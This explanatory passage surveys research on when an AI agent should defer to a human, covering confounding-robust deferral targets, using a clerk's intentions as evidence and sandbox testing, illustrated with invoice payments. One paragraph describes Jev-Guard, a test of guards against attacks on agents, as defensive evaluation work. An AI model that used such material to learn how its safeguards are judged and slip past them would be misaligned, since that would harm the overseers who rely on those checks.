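*A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses these ranges to decide when to defer. The user chooses Λ, the largest factor by which hidden information could have raised or lowered the odds of the person's choice. If the clerk pays half of all similar invoices and Λ is 4, the true chance of payment for any one of them is between 20% and 80%. Setting Λ to 1 assumes that hidden information had no effect on the choice. No finite Λ would be large enough for the phone calls, because the clerk always paid after a call and never paid without one.

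For each action, the method calculates the lowest and highest average result that fit the data and Λ. It then sets a target probability for deferring:

length of the overlap between the two ranges / length of their union.

In the paper's example, one treatment is worth between 5 and 15 and the other between 8 and 18. The ranges overlap by 7 of the 13 units they span together, so the target for deferring is 0.54. The method separately uses the midpoints of the ranges to give the treatments probabilities of 0.39 and 0.61. The final policy takes the option with the largest of the three numbers, which here is the second treatment. If that treatment's range were 7 to 17, the policy would defer, because the overlap would be 0.67 and the treatment's probability only 0.58.

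In simulations and on partly simulated health data, this method did better than nearly all the other learned policies. On the health data, it deferred less than a third as often as CARED, an earlier method whose training depends directly on single observed results. It also remained reliable when the chosen Λ was far from the true value, which matters because a company can only guess Λ. The method assumes that the expert who made the logged decisions would decide the same way after a deferral, but a clerk who sees the agent's proposal first may decide differently.

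The overlap rule would work badly for the invoice agent. Leaving an invoice unpaid is worth exactly 0 in the usual example, so its range is a single point, and its overlap with any other range has zero length. The agent would therefore never defer, even when paying could be worth anywhere from −500 to 8 and the better choice is unclear. Under an older rule, which Li and colleagues use for comparison, the agent defers whenever the range for the *difference* in value between two actions includes zero, so it would send this invoice to the clerk. Neither rule accounts for how good the clerk is.

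### Information in a person's intentions

If the clerk knows something the agent doesn't, the clerk's *intended* action is evidence about it. *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) shows that this evidence can be useful even when the person makes worse decisions than the agent.

In one simulation, a physician treats a patient over many visits and can see the patient's mood and finances, which privacy rules hide from the agent. The physician's decisions are worse than random. An agent that knows exactly how treatments work but ignores the physician does no better than random. An agent that also considers the treatment the physician is about to give does better than the physician, the first agent, and random choice.

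A clerk who is usually wrong could be useful in the same way. Suppose 100 doubtful invoices include 60 genuine and 40 forged ones, and the clerk trusts suppliers who phone to ask for payment. Fraudsters phone more often, so the 40 invoices the clerk wants to approve include 30 forgeries, while the 60 the clerk wants to block include only 10. The clerk makes the correct decision on 20 invoices. An agent that can't tell genuine invoices from forged ones and pays them all is correct on 60. If it does the opposite of what the clerk intends, it is correct on 80.

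Zhang and Bareinboim prove that the best policy with access to the person's intention is never worse than the best policy without it. The intention adds nothing if the person's decision depends only on things the agent can also observe. To use this result, the company would have to spend the clerk's time on every case, asking for a decision before showing the agent's proposal. It would also have to learn how the clerk's intentions relate to results. Paying the invoices the clerk approves would soon reveal the forgeries among them. But the company would also have to pay some of the blocked invoices to learn that most of them are genuine.

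### Trying the action in a sandbox

An agent can try both choices in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the systems it works with, where its actions have no outside effects. *PROVISO* (2026) gives a controller the sandbox results of a proposed sequence of actions before the agent commits to it. The actual outcome is available only for training and evaluation.

Testing an agent both with and without a safeguard can also prevent a false conclusion about the safeguard. *Jev-Guard* (2026) compares two guards on simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, half of which contained an attack. The agent committed no violations with either guard, but it also committed none without a guard, so the result is no evidence that the guards work. The agent completed 51 of the 64 tasks without an attack when using one guard and 57 when using the other.

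A company can use a copy of its accounts to check whether a payment would be a duplicate or overdraw the balance, but the copy doesn't show who owns the receiving account. To check that the new account belongs to the supplier, the company could send one cent to it and phone the supplier, on a number it already had, to ask whether the cent arrived.
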